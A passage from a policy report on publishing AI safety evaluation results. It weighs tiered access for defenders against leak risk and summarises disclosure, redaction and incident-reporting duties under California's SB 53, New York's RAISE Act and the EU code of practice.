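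The case for naming the models early depends on public pressure, and the evidence that this pressure works is weak. Leaving out the details has a clearer benefit, since it reduces the number of people the public version helps and their chance of success.

The full version is more useful to defenders, but each copy adds another chance of a leak. If ten organisations hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50 organisations, it is about 39%. FAR.AI could reduce this risk by giving each applicant only the parts they need for their stated purpose. For example, a government institute might need every transcript, while a researcher who studies grading errors might need only the graders' decisions and a sample of answers.

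Asking for "established" researchers may also exclude independent ones. FAR.AI has to judge borderline cases itself unless it sets up a committee like the one that reviews requests for Microsoft's protein data.

### What state laws require

In two American states, developers no longer have a completely free choice. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time they release a new frontier model, these large developers must publish summaries of:

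- their assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps they took under their own safety framework

A system card can contain all of this. The law requires only summaries, which is much less than STREAM recommends, so a developer can comply without publishing test questions, full methods or an outside evaluator's own report.

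The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a developer might not have to report how much its model helps a human hacker, although the developer's own framework may require this.

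The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. This makes it legally relevant whether someone could have obtained the information without the model, but the law doesn't specify whether a model's organized summary of scattered public information is "substantially similar" to the originals.

Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as these concerns allow. That limit is sensible, since an attacker could learn what to look for from a precise description of a withheld finding. But AGORA's text doesn't require developers to state whether a redaction affects their conclusions,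 as SecureBio does.

Trade secrets are a much broader reason for secrecy than the risk of misuse. A developer could cite them to withhold a testing method that would help readers but not attackers. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published its good results and redacted the bad ones might break it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

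The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same rules on publication, redaction and misleading statements. Large developers that fail to publish a required document face a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

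Both states also deliberately keep some information from the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and these reports are exempt from public records laws. The offices will publish anonymised summaries every year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These might eventually help researchers look for changes in misuse, but they will cover only very serious incidents, which should be too rare to reveal much.

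These duties apply to companies that train frontier models, so an independent tester such as SecureBio or FAR.AI decides for itself what to publish, subject to any contract with the developer. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include risk transparency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors now wants to let states keep stronger rules.

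### The European code

The European Union's code of practice relies more on disclosure to officials. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do must keep documentation of their models and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also give companies that build products on their models the information those companies need, normally within 14 days. The code's transparency chapter recommends releasing documentation to the public but doesn't require it.

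The code has a separate chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, those that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers to it for the additional documentation these models need.

Documents given to officials reach far fewer potential attackers than published ones, and officials can demand details that would be too dangerous to publish. But a hospital choosing a chatbot can't use a document that only the AI Office has seen. The hospital would benefit only if the office acted on the information or published its own conclusion.
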